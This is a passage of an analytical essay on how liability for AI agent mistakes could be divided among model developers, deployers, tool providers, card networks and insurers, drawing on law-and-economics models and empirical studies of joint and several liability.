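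A similar rule would have suited the PocketOS deletion. A hosting company could agree to pay for any deletion made through its interface unless it had offered an undo period, and the customer could agree to pay if it had switched the undo period off. Under that rule, Railway would have paid in April, and PocketOS would probably pay for the same mistake today if it had switched the undo period off.

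The card networks have begun to adapt to purchases by agents. In April 2025 Mastercard announced Agent Pay and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce. Both give an agent a token that replaces the card number, and the network can tie the token to that agent and to limits the cardholder sets. In October 2025 Visa added the Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets an agent sign its requests so that a shop can tell it apart from a malicious bot.

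These measures help most with unauthorised orders. If a thief steals the token, or an agent tries to spend $900 against a $200 limit, the network may be able to block the payment or show afterwards that nobody approved it. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Use is unauthorised when the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit.

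Mistaken orders are harder. Suppose Alice asks her assistant for two concert tickets for Friday, and it buys two for Saturday, within her spending limit. She gave the assistant her card, so the bank can say she authorised it to pay. The shop delivered exactly what the assistant ordered. The mistake is neither fraud nor faulty goods. The 2025 announcements were more about identifying agents and recording consent than about creating a new kind of dispute for misunderstandings.

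OpenAI makes users of its own agent features responsible for transactions and tells them to report errors promptly to their bank or payment provider. Alice would therefore take a mistake made by software to a bank that usually attributes disputed charges to either a thief or the shop. The shop is unlikely to recover the cost from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, which apply to shops that supply it with product listings, cap its total liability at $1,000 and require the shop to indemnify it.

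The networks could close this gap with another liability shift. If the cardholder signed an instruction to buy tickets for Friday and the agent ordered them for Saturday, the firm that supplied the agent would owe their price. That would give suppliers a reason to compare the order with the instruction before paying. It would not work for vague requests such as "get me something nice for dinner", because the supplier would have no clear instruction to compare with the order.

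Card rules also cover only the price of a purchase. They would not compensate Z for a break-in or the guesthouse for empty rooms. And they work because the network can cut off a shop or bank that breaks them, and few can do without access. Nobody has that power over everyone who publishes a tool for agents.

### Insurance

A deployer that may have to bear $954,000 will want insurance, but its ordinary policy may not cover the loss. The standard American general liability policy covers bodily injury and damage to tangible property, and it does not count electronic data as tangible property. It would probably not cover the ferry operator's deleted reservations even if a human clerk had deleted them.

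Insurers have also been adding exclusions for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove cover for injury or damage arising out of generative AI. For policies covering professional mistakes and company directors, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI. Insurers can choose whether to add such clauses, so two tour companies running the same agent may have very different protection.

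Policies for technology errors and cyber incidents fit the tour company's case better, if they contain no such exclusion. There is also a small market for insurance written specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that covers legal claims when an AI product performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched the same year, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and independent tests.

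Armilla evaluates a model before insuring it, and Munich Re uses measured error rates to set the price. A firm that cannot show how often its agent fails may pay more or get no cover. Insurance is therefore one of the better arguments for dividing the risk by contract, because an insurer can ask for a safeguard before the first accident, while a court can only rule afterwards that the firm should have had one.

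Insurance does not remove the caps in the suppliers' terms, however. An insurer that pays the ferry operator normally takes over the tour company's rights against its suppliers, subject to those caps, so it could recover at most the same $46,000. The premium will therefore reflect almost the whole risk, even if the developer could have prevented the accident.

The indemnity can also leave the tour company with an uninsured loss, because liability policies commonly exclude obligations that a business took on only by contract. If the ferry operator sues the developer and the developer invokes its indemnity, the tour company's policy may not cover the developer's claim, even if it would cover a claim by the ferry operator.

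Insurers worry about losses that happen at the same time. They can pay for one burnt warehouse because the other warehouses they insure don't usually burn on the same day. Because most prominent agents run on the same three model families, a faulty update to one family could produce thousands of claims in a week. Insurers are likely to respond with low coverage limits or more exclusions. Making insurance compulsory would bring in more customers, but it would not make their claims less likely to arrive together.

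### Bargaining power and unfair terms

Coase's rancher and farmer could bargain over the fence, but a ten-person travel agency has to accept Google's standard terms or go without. IMDA's working group worried that stronger parties would disclaim responsibility for many incidents and leave everyone further down the chain with the risk. Consumers would bear much of it, although they know the least about how an agent can fail.

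Defenders of contract reasonably argue that standard terms keep prices low, and that a developer earning $40,000 from a customer cannot promise to cover every million-dollar accident that customer might cause. The customer also chooses the agent's task and permissions. Large customers negotiate, and FKKS advise that deployers can ask suppliers to indemnify them for an agent's unauthorised conduct. In return, suppliers can ask that a person approve risky steps.

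The reply is more convincing for an airline than for the travel agency. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all cap damages at a year's fees, a small business can't get better protection by switching between them. Similar terms don't prove that the suppliers are abusing their power, since they may all have judged the risk in the same way. Whether small customers can pay extra for a higher cap, as people can when they send a valuable parcel, would be better evidence. Whether firms can adjust access fees to reflect the risk is a separate question.

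Suppliers also pass responsibility down to people who use agents at home. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for all activity under their accounts, and Y tells Alice much the same. Members of IMDA's group asked at what point disclaimers should "stop", because they were concerned that a firm could avoid responsibility for a bad outcome simply by warning that it might happen.

A warning is more defensible when the user can act on it. If Y tells Alice that the assistant sometimes buys the wrong thing, she can set a low spending limit. A warning that it may "take unexpected actions" would not have helped her prevent the break-in. IMDA's group proposed that disclaimers should describe an agent's abilities and limits in language that users understand, and that developers should not overstate its reliability and then rely on sweeping disclaimers.

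Some countries already limit such terms. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which IMDA cites, follows a British statute of the same name. Under the Act, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and it can exclude liability for other negligent losses only if the term is reasonable. When judging a cap on damages, a court considers whether the business could have bought insurance. The Act also stops a business from making a consumer indemnify it for negligence unless that is reasonable, so Y would have great difficulty making Alice repay Z's $100,000.

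These rules give the travel agency less protection. A business can challenge another firm's standard terms under the Act, but it may lose that right when a foreign law governs the contract. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with customers outside Europe, so a Singapore travel agency might have to rely on California's rules. American courts generally enforce liability caps between businesses, though FKKS expect them to look closely at a disclaimer by a firm that designed or controlled the agent.

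A legislature could leave the caps alone and forbid only the most one-sided clauses. Colorado's 2026 act already stops developers and deployers from using contracts to avoid the cost of their own discrimination. If a similar ban covered negligence, and a court found the developer 40 percent to blame in the ferry operator's case, the developer would have to pay $400,000 itself, even if the tour company had agreed to indemnify it.

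## How each sharing rule changes spending on safety

A developer that expects to pay $400,000 after an accident has a reason to spend something on preventing it. Since about 1980, economists have studied how firms behave when they share a loss, mostly with examples about landfills and careless hunters. Their main result is that when several firms can each reduce the same risk, usually no fixed division of the loss makes all of them do enough.

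### Three precautions and one loss

In an invented example, an agent has a 20 percent chance each year of causing a stranger a $1,000,000 loss, so the expected loss is $200,000 a year. Three firms can each take one precaution, and the reductions in risk add together.

| Firm | Precaution | Yearly cost | Cut in the yearly chance | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to ask before risky steps | $30,000 | 5 points | $50,000 |
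| Deployer | Narrow the agent's permissions | $10,000 | 5 points | $50,000 |
| Tool provider | Hold unusual requests | $15,000 | 3 points | $30,000 |

All three are worth taking. Together they cost $55,000, avoid $130,000 of expected loss and bring the yearly chance down to 7 percent.

Suppose the law makes the firms strictly liable in fixed shares. The developer pays the full $30,000 for its training but saves only its share of the $50,000, so it acts only if its share is above 60 percent. The deployer needs a share above 20 percent, and the tool provider needs one above 50 percent. Because these thresholds add up to 130 percent and the shares can total only 100 percent, no fixed split leads all three firms to act.

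| Division of the loss | Who takes the precaution | Yearly chance of harm | Precautions plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays the victim | Nobody | 20% | $200,000 |
| The developer pays everything | Developer | 15% | $180,000 |
| The deployer pays everything | Deployer | 15% | $160,000 |
| One third each | Deployer | 15% | $160,000 |
| Developer 65%, deployer 25%, tool provider 10% | Developer and deployer | 10% | $140,000 |
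| The ideal, which no fixed split reaches | All three | 7% | $125,000 |

The 65/25/10 split still saves $60,000 of the possible $75,000, so a sensible division is far better than none. The example also assumes that the firms don't pay one another to take precautions, though contracts and prices can sometimes lead them to do so.

If each precaution had cost less than a third of the loss it prevented, an equal split would have worked. But safety spending is rarely a single purchase. A developer can always test a little more, and ideally it would continue until the last dollar of testing prevented exactly one dollar of expected loss. Write *L* for the loss, *x* for the firm's spending and *p*(*x*) for the chance of harm, so that −*p*′(*x*) is the fall in that chance from one more dollar. The ideal stopping point is where

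−*p*′(*x*) × *L* = 1

A firm that bears a share *s* of the loss stops where

−*s* × *p*′(*x*) × *L* = 1

The two conditions match only if *s* is 1, and if the firms' payments must add up to the loss, at most one firm can bear all of it. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) derives the same result for a manufacturer and its customer, who both invest too little in safety whenever each bears only part of the loss.

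Bengt Holmström proved a general version in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). If the members of a team divide exactly what they produce, and nobody can reward each person's effort separately, no division makes all of them work as hard as they should. One remedy is to let the members' payments add up to something other than what the team produces, for instance by having an outsider collect a penalty from everybody when the result falls short.

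### Why negligence can succeed where a fixed split fails

A negligence rule avoids the 100 percent limit because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, so a firm that is the only careless one bears the full cost of its carelessness. Suppose courts know about all three precautions and treat omitting any of them as careless. If the deployer and the tool provider have taken theirs, the chance of harm is 12 percent without the developer's training and 7 percent with it. A careless developer would be liable for at least that five-point difference, or $50,000 a year, so it spends the $30,000 on training. Likewise, the deployer spends $10,000 to avoid $50,000 in liability, and the tool provider spends $15,000 to avoid $30,000.

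The three firms might instead all be careless, each counting on the others to pay part of the damages. Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, analysed a rule that deals with this. The victim could collect all the damages from whichever careless party it chose, and that party could not claim contribution from the rest (Ben-Shahar, 1997, *Causation and Foreseeability*). If the victim were equally likely to choose any of the three firms, each would expect to pay about $67,000 a year, which is more than any of the precautions costs. Once one firm took care to avoid liability, the other two would each expect to pay $75,000 or more, giving them even more reason to take care too.

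This works only if courts can recognise a missing precaution. Suppose the developer is liable only for the accidents that its training would have prevented, but victims can prove only half the time that it skipped the training. Its expected liability falls from $50,000 to $25,000, so skipping the training now saves it $5,000 a year.

A negligence rule also fails to encourage precautions that no firm had a duty to take. Suppose a joint test of the model, the tool and the deployer's instructions would cost $20,000 and cut the chance of harm by another four percentage points, reducing expected losses by $40,000. If no court would hold that any one of the firms had a duty to run the test, all three can skip it without being found negligent. This may be common, since Zheng and colleagues found no specification that named an owner for the bridges between agent protocols. Strict liability works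 better here because a firm that bears more than half of every loss would save money by running the test, even if no court had ever considered one.

Liability can't make a firm guard against something it has never thought of. Ben-Shahar traces this point to Calabresi, who saw no sense in threatening an injurer who puts the probability of the harm at zero. But a firm may know that its product has risks it hasn't identified. Liability then gives it a reason to investigate, or to release the product more cautiously. Ben-Shahar therefore suggests excusing only risks that would have cost too much to foresee. A $20,000 joint test would be a cheap way to foresee a risk, but it would be expensive to check the million or so combinations that Zhang and colleagues calculated for a hundred versions of each component.

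Under negligence, the victim also bears the remaining 7 percent chance of harm, an expected loss of $70,000 a year. If the agent earns the three firms $50,000 a year after they have paid for their precautions, it does more harm than good, but careful firms have no reason to withdraw it unless they are strictly liable. But strict liability can also make a firm pay for losses that would have happened without its product. The firm might then give up a worthwhile business, though it wouldn't waste money on useless precautions, since these wouldn't reduce what it owes.

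Doubt about causation can weaken incentives under either rule. Suppose a developer's model causes 40 percent of a certain kind of loss, and nobody can tell which cases those are. Under the usual standard of proof, the developer would never pay, so it would have no reason to improve the model. With proportional awards, like those for loss of chance, its total bill would equal the harm it caused. Ben-Shahar reports that the legal scholar David Kaye defended the usual standard by comparing the size of courts' errors. If there is a 40 percent chance that the defendant caused a $100 loss, denying compensation is wrong by $40 on average, while awarding $40 is wrong by $48. But the developer's spending on safety depends more on its total bill than on the accuracy of each verdict.

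### Joint and several liability when everyone can pay

*Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1989) extended the analysis to many of the rules courts use to divide damages. A later survey, *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998), explains the results with the example of two firms that dump waste at the same landfill, where each load does more damage than the one before.

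Suppose the damage, in thousands of dollars, is the square of the total number of loads. Each of the two firms dumps two loads, so the damage is $16,000. A third load would save either firm $8,500 in disposal costs but raise the damage by $9,000, to $25,000. Because the added damage exceeds the saving, a court would treat a third load as careless.

If one firm dumps a third load anyway, the result depends on the rule:

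- Under negligence with joint and several liability, it owes the whole $9,000 increase, so it is better off not dumping the load.
- Under negligence with several liability, it owes only its share by weight, which is three loads out of five, or $5,400. It comes out $3,100 ahead. The other $3,600 belongs to the careful firm's share, which the careful firm does not owe, so the victim bears it.
- Under strict liability with shares by weight, its bill rises from $8,000 to $15,000. That is $1,500 less than it saves, so it dumps the load. The other firm's bill rises by the remaining $2,000.

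Under strict liability, joint and several liability has the same effect as several liability as long as both firms can pay. The victim recovers everything, and each firm's share after contribution is the same under both rules. Both rules lead to too much waste, for the same reason that no fixed split worked for the three precautions.

The advantage of joint and several liability under negligence is smaller where courts divide damages by fault instead of by weight. Careful firms have no share, so if only one firm was careless, it pays all the damages even under several liability. But several liability still leads a careless firm to spend too little on safety if a court can assign fault to somebody who will never pay. Suppose an attacker plants a hidden instruction on a web page, and the deployer carelessly fails to filter it out. If a court puts 70 percent of the fault on the attacker, the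 deployer owes only 30 percent of the damages under several liability. The deployer would then spend at most $15,000 on a filter that prevents $50,000 of expected loss.

*The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that joint and several liability suits cases where one party can monitor and control the others, as a main contractor can with subcontractors on a building project, while proportionate shares may suit parties that act independently. The firm that builds an agent often has similar control, since it chooses the tools and can drop a bad one. A tool provider usually can't control the other firms, so making it liable for their shares of the harm would do less for safety.

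### Charging each firm for the harm it adds

In 1991, the economists Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson proposed getting around the limit of 100 percent by charging each party the difference between the actual damage and the damage that would have occurred without that party. At the landfill, one firm's two loads alone would have caused $4,000 of damage, so each firm pays $12,000. A third load from either firm would cause another $9,000 of damage and add the same amount to that firm's bill, so neither firm dumps one.

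The two firms together pay $24,000 for $16,000 of damage. Ben-Shahar notes that the state could collect the extra $8,000 as a fine, which would give it a role much like that of Holmström's outsider. But the victim and the firms would then have a reason to settle privately and keep that money from the state.

The mismatch is larger in a composition failure. If the model, the tool and the deployer's instructions were all but-for causes of an agent's mistake, each firm would owe the full $1,000,000. All three precautions would be worth taking, but the firms would then expect to pay $210,000 a year for $70,000 of expected harm. If the agent earned the three firms a total of $150,000 a year before damages, they would shut it down even though it did more good than harm.

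The opposite happens when either of two causes would have been enough to cause the harm, as when two tools leak the same password. Neither provider would owe anything, so courts would need an exception like the one for two fires that merge.

Other scholars have looked for the most logical way to divide a single loss. Ben-Shahar imagines two fires, one with a 10 percent chance of destroying a field by itself and the other with a 20 percent chance. Together they have a 50 percent chance, so the combination adds 20 points. Mario Rizzo and Frank Arnold proposed assigning each fire its own risk plus half of the extra, which makes 20 and 30 points, or 40 and 60 percent of the loss. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages how much each cause adds across every order in which the causes could arrive. It gives the same answer for two fires. Critics replied that logic alone does not require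 splitting the extra in half. Even if it did, a firm that pays 40 percent of the loss has only 40 percent of the incentive it should have.

### Firms that cannot pay

A firm is called *judgment-proof* if it has too few assets to pay for the damage it might cause. It can ignore the part of the loss it couldn't pay. In Jacob and Lovat (2016), *Economic Analysis of Liability Apportionment Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, a firm worth $1 million that might cause $10 million of damage behaves as if the damage were only $1 million.

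The ten-person travel agency might have $40,000. If it were the deployer in the three-precaution example, narrowing the agent's permissions would cost $10,000 and reduce its expected payments by $2,000, which is 5 percent of $40,000. The agency would need more than $200,000 at stake for this precaution, the cheapest in the chain, to be worth buying. A firm with no assets has no financial reason to take any care, whatever share a court assigns it.

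Jacob and Lovat study a technology supplier and a business that uses the technology, neither of which could pay for an accident alone. Suppose the loss is $1,000,000, the developer has $800,000 and the deployer has $500,000. For the victim to recover everything, the developer must pay at least $500,000 and the deployer at least $200,000, so a court can only choose how to split the remaining $300,000. Jacob and Lovat find that the business using the technology takes too little care under every division that fully compensates the victim.

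Joint and several liability can increase spending on safety when some of the firms are insolvent. In the three-precaution example, a developer that bears a third of the loss doesn't train the model to ask first. If the other two firms have no money and the developer must cover their shares, it bears the whole loss, and the training is worth paying for.

But the rule can also make things worse. Kornhauser and Revesz describe a "domino" effect, in which one firm's insolvency leads a second firm to act as if it were insolvent too. It occurs when spending reduces the size of a loss instead of its probability. Suppose a penniless deployer's agent is certain to leak customer records, causing a loss of $1,000,000. The tool provider, whose share is 40 percent, could reduce the loss to $700,000 by limiting how many records one request can fetch.

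| Tool provider's assets | Most it would spend on the limit under several liability | Most it would spend under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $500,000 | $120,000 | $0 |
| $2,000,000 | $120,000 | $300,000 |

Under several liability, a provider with $500,000 would owe $400,000 without the limit and $280,000 with it, so the limit saves it $120,000. Under joint and several liability, it would owe $1,000,000 without the limit and $700,000 with it. Either amount is more than it has, so the limit saves it nothing. A provider with $2,000,000 would save the full $300,000 under joint and several liability, which is what the limit is worth to the victims.

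So joint and several liability suits chains in which at least one firm can pay for the whole loss. The largest model developers could pay for most losses. A chain made up of a small deployer, a start-up and a volunteer who provides a free tool could not, and making any one of them liable for everything may lead that party to stop worrying about the size of the loss. Ben-Shahar lists injurers who can't pay damages among the reasons for preferring safety regulation to lawsuits, since a regulator can demand precautions before anyone has to pay.

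### What a claim is worth in settlement

Many claims never reach a verdict, so firms also respond to what victims can obtain in negotiations. Kornhauser and Revesz consider a victim who has lost $100 and sues two defendants who are equally at fault. The victim has a 50 percent chance of winning against each. Winning against one doesn't affect the chance of winning against the other, so each row of outcomes in the table is equally likely.

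| Outcome at trial | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| The victim wins against both | $100 | $100 |
| The victim wins only against the first | $50 | $100 |
| The victim wins only against the second | $50 | $100 |
| The victim loses against both | $0 | $0 |
| Average | $50 | $75 |

The claim is worth 50% more under joint and several liability, even though both defendants have plenty of money. Kornhauser (2013) points out in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* that this also changes how much care firms take beforehand. Whether that is an improvement depends on why the victim wins only half the time. If both firms were careless and the evidence is just hard to get, the higher value brings their expected payments closer to the harm they did. If there is real doubt about whether they were careless, it overcharges them.

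The higher value also makes settlement harder. Each defendant expects to lose $37.50 at trial. If the first settles for that amount, the second faces a 50 percent chance of paying the remaining $62.50, so it expects to lose $31.25 and won't settle for more. The victim would then get $68.75 on average, less than the $75 expected from taking both to court, at least if lawyers cost nothing.

If the victim always wins against both defendants or against neither, the claim is worth $50 under either rule. Joint and several liability then encourages settlement, because the victim can settle with one defendant for $25 and the other for $37.50, or $62.50 in total. Agent cases probably fall between this case and one where the two outcomes are independent. Whether the agent broke into Z's servers is the same question for every firm in the chain, but a court could find that Y tested properly and the developer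 didn't, or the reverse.

A firm with a small share of the fault has the most reason to dislike the rule. Suppose again that the victim's chances of winning against each firm are independent, and that the tool provider is 25 percent at fault and the developer 75 percent. The tool provider expects to pay $31.25 and the developer $43.75, because the victim sometimes wins only against the tool provider and collects the whole $100 from it.

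Victims share the cost of insolvency under joint and several liability too. Kornhauser and Revesz calculate that if one of two equally responsible defendants has only $40, the victim's expected recovery falls from $75 to $60, while the solvent defendant's expected payment rises from $37.50 to $40. The victim bears most of the shortfall because it sometimes wins only against the defendant that can't pay in full.

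### What happened in American delivery rooms

Many American states have limited joint and several liability since the 1980s, which lets economists test these theories. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2006) examined records of millions of American births from 1989 to 2001. In that period 25 states changed at least one of four liability laws, and the study compared births in the same counties before and after the changes. The reforms to joint and several liability generally let a victim collect full damages from a defendant only if that defendant was at least 50 percent responsible.

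After states limited joint and several liability, doctors performed fewer caesarean sections and induced labour less often, and mothers had fewer complications. Caps on damages for pain and suffering had the opposite effects. There was little sign that the extra procedures under the caps affected infants' health.

The design is fairly convincing. Most of the laws covered all kinds of injury, so legislators were probably not reacting to trends in childbirth. Some states' courts later struck the laws down, so the data cover the end of some reforms as well as the beginning. The reforms also had no effect on complications that doctors could not have prevented.

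*Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a review, describes a separate study by Iizuka of hospital records from 1994 to 2007. That study also found fewer preventable complications after states limited joint and several liability, but its results for caps on damages for pain and suffering were mixed.

These findings seem to contradict the landfill model, in which joint and several liability makes negligent parties more careful. Currie and MacLeod explain that a doctor who may have to pay for a colleague's mistake gains less from being careful, because the doctor's liability depends less on the doctor's own care. This can't happen in the landfill model, where courts never make mistakes and a careful firm never pays. Real courts do make mistakes, so a rich model developer that victims sue after every accident, however well it tested, may be in much the same position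 as the doctors.

The comparison has limits, because doctors are insured and their premiums depend more on their specialty and area than on their own record. Currie and MacLeod argue that doctors mainly want to avoid being sued at all, because a lawsuit takes up their time and damages their reputations. A software firm that pays its own damages and has a large legal department may respond more to the amount of money at stake.

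In a wider study, *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (2012), Dan Carvell, Currie and MacLeod found that limits on joint and several liability were associated with lower rates of accidental death in the United States. In their theory, the rule's effect depends on whether courts can observe care and on how the parties' actions combine to cause harm, both of which are hard to establish in an agent chain. Statewide death rates also don't measure what firms spend on safety. Lower liability costs could have saved lives by making medicines and safety equipment cheaper, without making anybody more careful.

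### What pilots did when they could no longer sue

Another American law, the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, removed one party's liability completely. By the early 1990s, lawsuits had helped to drive Cessna and Beech out of making small aeroplanes. The Act ended product liability claims against the makers of aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once an aircraft was more than 18 years old. About 65 percent of the fleet was already over that age when the law took effect. Those planes had already been designed and built, so the law could not change how much care the makers had taken.

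Helland and Tabarrok used this to isolate the behaviour of owners and pilots. They followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and compared accidents before and after the aircraft lost their cover, allowing for age, model and year.

| Comparison | Change in the chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| Aircraft over 18 after the act, compared with aircraft still covered | Down 11.2% |
| Aircraft that turned 18 in the years after the act | Down 11.6% |
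| An imaginary act in 1987, as a check | No significant change |
| Aircraft aged 19 compared with aircraft aged 17 | Down about 15%, not statistically significant |

A later version of the research put the reduction at about 13.6 percent, according to Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013).

The pilots' behaviour helps explain the reduction. They seem to have taken more care because they knew that they or their families could no longer sue the manufacturer. Once that right ended for an aircraft's age group, the proportion of those aircraft still flying fell by about 5 percent. Night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by 67 percent from a low level, and pilots wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often.

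The result is relevant to PocketOS, which suffered the loss and also controlled where it stored its token. A firm like that would probably keep better backups if it knew no supplier would compensate it. That is a good reason to reduce a victim's compensation when the victim was careless, as courts already can. The same reason doesn't apply to an outsider such as Z.

The study also can't show whether model developers would spend less on safety if a law ended their liability. A company that sold a plane in 1976 couldn't make that plane's design less safe in 1994, but the developer of a hosted model can cut safety testing before its next update.

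## Whether a deployer's liability reaches the developer through prices

A developer that cuts safety testing saves money, but deployers may notice and pay less for its model. If they do, a law that makes only deployers liable still gives developers a reason to be careful, and it hardly matters whom victims sue. Similarly, in Coase's example of a rancher and a farmer, a fence gets built whoever is liable. Several recent economic models of AI supply chains test this idea, and their results differ largely because of different assumptions about what deployers can see and when the firms agree on a price.

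The argument for yes is short. Take the developer that could spend $30,000 a year on training its model to ask before risky steps, which avoids $50,000 of expected loss:

1. If the deployer must pay for every accident, the safer model saves it $50,000 a year.
2. It will therefore pay up to $50,000 a year more for that model.
3. The developer can charge an extra $40,000, spend $30,000 on the training and keep $10,000.
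4. If the developer were liable instead, it would do the same training to avoid paying the $50,000 itself, and would raise its fee to cover the accidents that remained.

Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier proved in 2005 that, for ordinary products, making users solely liable for harm to third parties works perfectly if the users can pay and everyone can see how much the manufacturer invests in safety, according to the summary in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025). Both conditions are doubtful for AI agents.

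### One developer and several travel agencies

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one developer that sells access to several competing firms. The example is a group of travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency pays the fine or loses the reputation, and the developer loses nothing directly. The firms move in this order:

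1. The developer chooses how much to invest in safety.
2. Each agency bargains with the developer over its access fee.
3. Each agency chooses how much safety work of its own to add.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

An agency's cost for each unit of business, leaving out the access fee, is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

- *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model.
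- *b* sets the size of the accident costs that training can reduce.
- *k* is the number of safety training examples the agency collects.
- *n* is the number the developer collects, plus one to represent the model's starting level of safety.
- *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's general examples carry over to the agency's work.
- *β* measures how quickly accidents fall as the examples accumulate.

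Suppose *ρ* and *β* are both one half. The developer's 10,000 examples are then worth as much to an agency as 100 of its own. If the agency adds 300, the total is 400 and the preventable accident cost is *b*/20. Halving that cost requires a total of 1,600. The agency could reach it by adding 1,200 more examples. The developer would need about 1.7 million in all, though its examples would help every agency.

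Each agency aims for a fixed total number of examples, at which one more would cost as much as it saves. If the developer supplies more of them, the agency collects fewer. So unless the developer supplies more than the agencies' target, its work saves them money without making the chatbots any safer.

The developer gets back only part of that saving through the fee. It has already spent the money when the bargaining starts, so the agencies have no reason to reimburse it in full. Suppose a project costs $300,000 and would save each of ten agencies $50,000, or $500,000 in total. If the developer can bargain for 40 percent of the saving, it collects $200,000, so it will turn the project down.

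The shortfall can be larger than the split suggests. With flat subscription fees, equal bargaining power and *ρ* at one half, Tsoy's formulas imply the developer collects about a quarter of the amount of data that would be best for the industry, as long as the agencies still add some of their own. Charging by the token makes the shortfall worse because it also discourages the agencies from using the model.

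The agencies, by contrast, tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from its rivals. This isn't necessarily too much investment for the public, since industry profit leaves out harm to people outside the industry. More competition can reduce total safety investment, because each additional rival reduces what an agency earns.

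### Making the developer liable in the same model

In an appendix, Tsoy makes the developer liable for accidents as well. If the law only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the developer, the fee rises by the same amount and both firms invest what they did before. Suppose an agency expects $100,000 of accident costs a year and the law moves $40,000 of that to the developer. The developer adds $40,000 to the fee, so the agency still pays $100,000 in total.

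Increasing total liability makes safety work more valuable but also cuts everyone's profits, which discourages investment. Tsoy finds that investment rises if training can prevent most of the harm the added liability covers.

The result that moving liability changes nothing depends on a different order of moves from the main model's. In the appendix, the developer and the agency agree on the fee and the agency's safety work together, because a liable developer cares how careful its customers are. This assumes that the developer can check that work and enforce the agreement. If the agency instead chose its safety work after settling the fee, as in the main model, it would consider only the accident costs it still bore. Fixed shares create the same problem, and a price alone doesn't fix it. With half of the preventable costs moved to the developer and *β* at one half, the formula implies that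 the agency would aim for 37 percent less safety data.

Tsoy limits the analysis to everyday errors that become predictably rarer as training data grow, and excludes catastrophes. The analysis also leaves out tool providers, so nothing in it corresponds to Railway's missing undo period. More importantly, an accident affects the firms' decisions only if somebody charges them for it. If the guesthouse bears the $3,000 loss itself, no agency will pay more for a model that would have prevented it.

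A second appendix counts uncompensated harm when judging what would be best for society. This doesn't always favour more safety investment. Safer chatbots are cheaper to run, so the agencies use them to do more business, which can cause more of the accidents that no training prevents.

### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a less comforting result about rules that apply only to the firm nearest the customer. They assume that a developer builds a general-purpose model with some level of safety and a specialist firm then makes it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms agree on how to split the revenue before either invests. Each firm's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds.

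The table uses the numbers from their simplest examples, with the revenue split equally. The units are arbitrary.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist's product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and the final product 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

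Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to the product's safety regardless of what the developer has done. A developer that did nothing would leave the product at 0.25 and lose half its revenue. A floor of 0.49 removes that penalty, because the specialist must raise the product to the floor if the developer doesn't. The developer therefore stops investing, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it would be without the rule.

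A lower floor can reduce safety more. With a floor of 0.38, the developer still earns slightly more by doing nothing, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.38. Laufer and his co-authors prove that some floor below the unregulated level reduces safety unless one firm takes all the revenue. A floor at or above the unregulated level cannot reduce safety.

In the last row of the table, suitable rules bind both firms. Each can then invest knowing that the other must invest too, and both earn more than they did without rules.

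In Tsoy's model, by contrast, agencies make up for missing safety work even without a rule, because each aims for a fixed total amount of safety work. A floor below that total therefore gives the developer no new chance to save money. The developer also bargains over its fee after investing, so an agency left to do more of the work pays less for access. Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and his co-authors' use of quadratic costs and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining.

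Neither rule is a liability rule. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer notes that the model leaves open whether to use liability, audits or taxes, and compares the problem to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while imposing no duties on their suppliers. The closest legal equivalent would be a negligence rule that excused any deployer whose product met a modest standard and never held developers liable. Under strict liability, a deployer would pay for accidents even if its product exceeded that standard, so it would still have a reason to want a safer model.

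### Safety that the buyer cannot see

De Chiara, Manna and Singh compare developer and user liability. Their user is a professional, such as a doctor or an engineer, who can pay to check an AI system's advice before acting on it. The developer can pay to make the advice more accurate, but the user cannot see whether the developer has done so.

If only the deployer is liable and it cannot tell how accurate a system is, the developer spends nothing to improve accuracy beyond what the technology provides for free, because it could not charge more for a more accurate system. If the deployer could see the accuracy, making it alone liable would lead both sides to the ideal choices. Prices therefore do not pass the deployer's liability on to the developer when the deployer cannot tell which model is safer.

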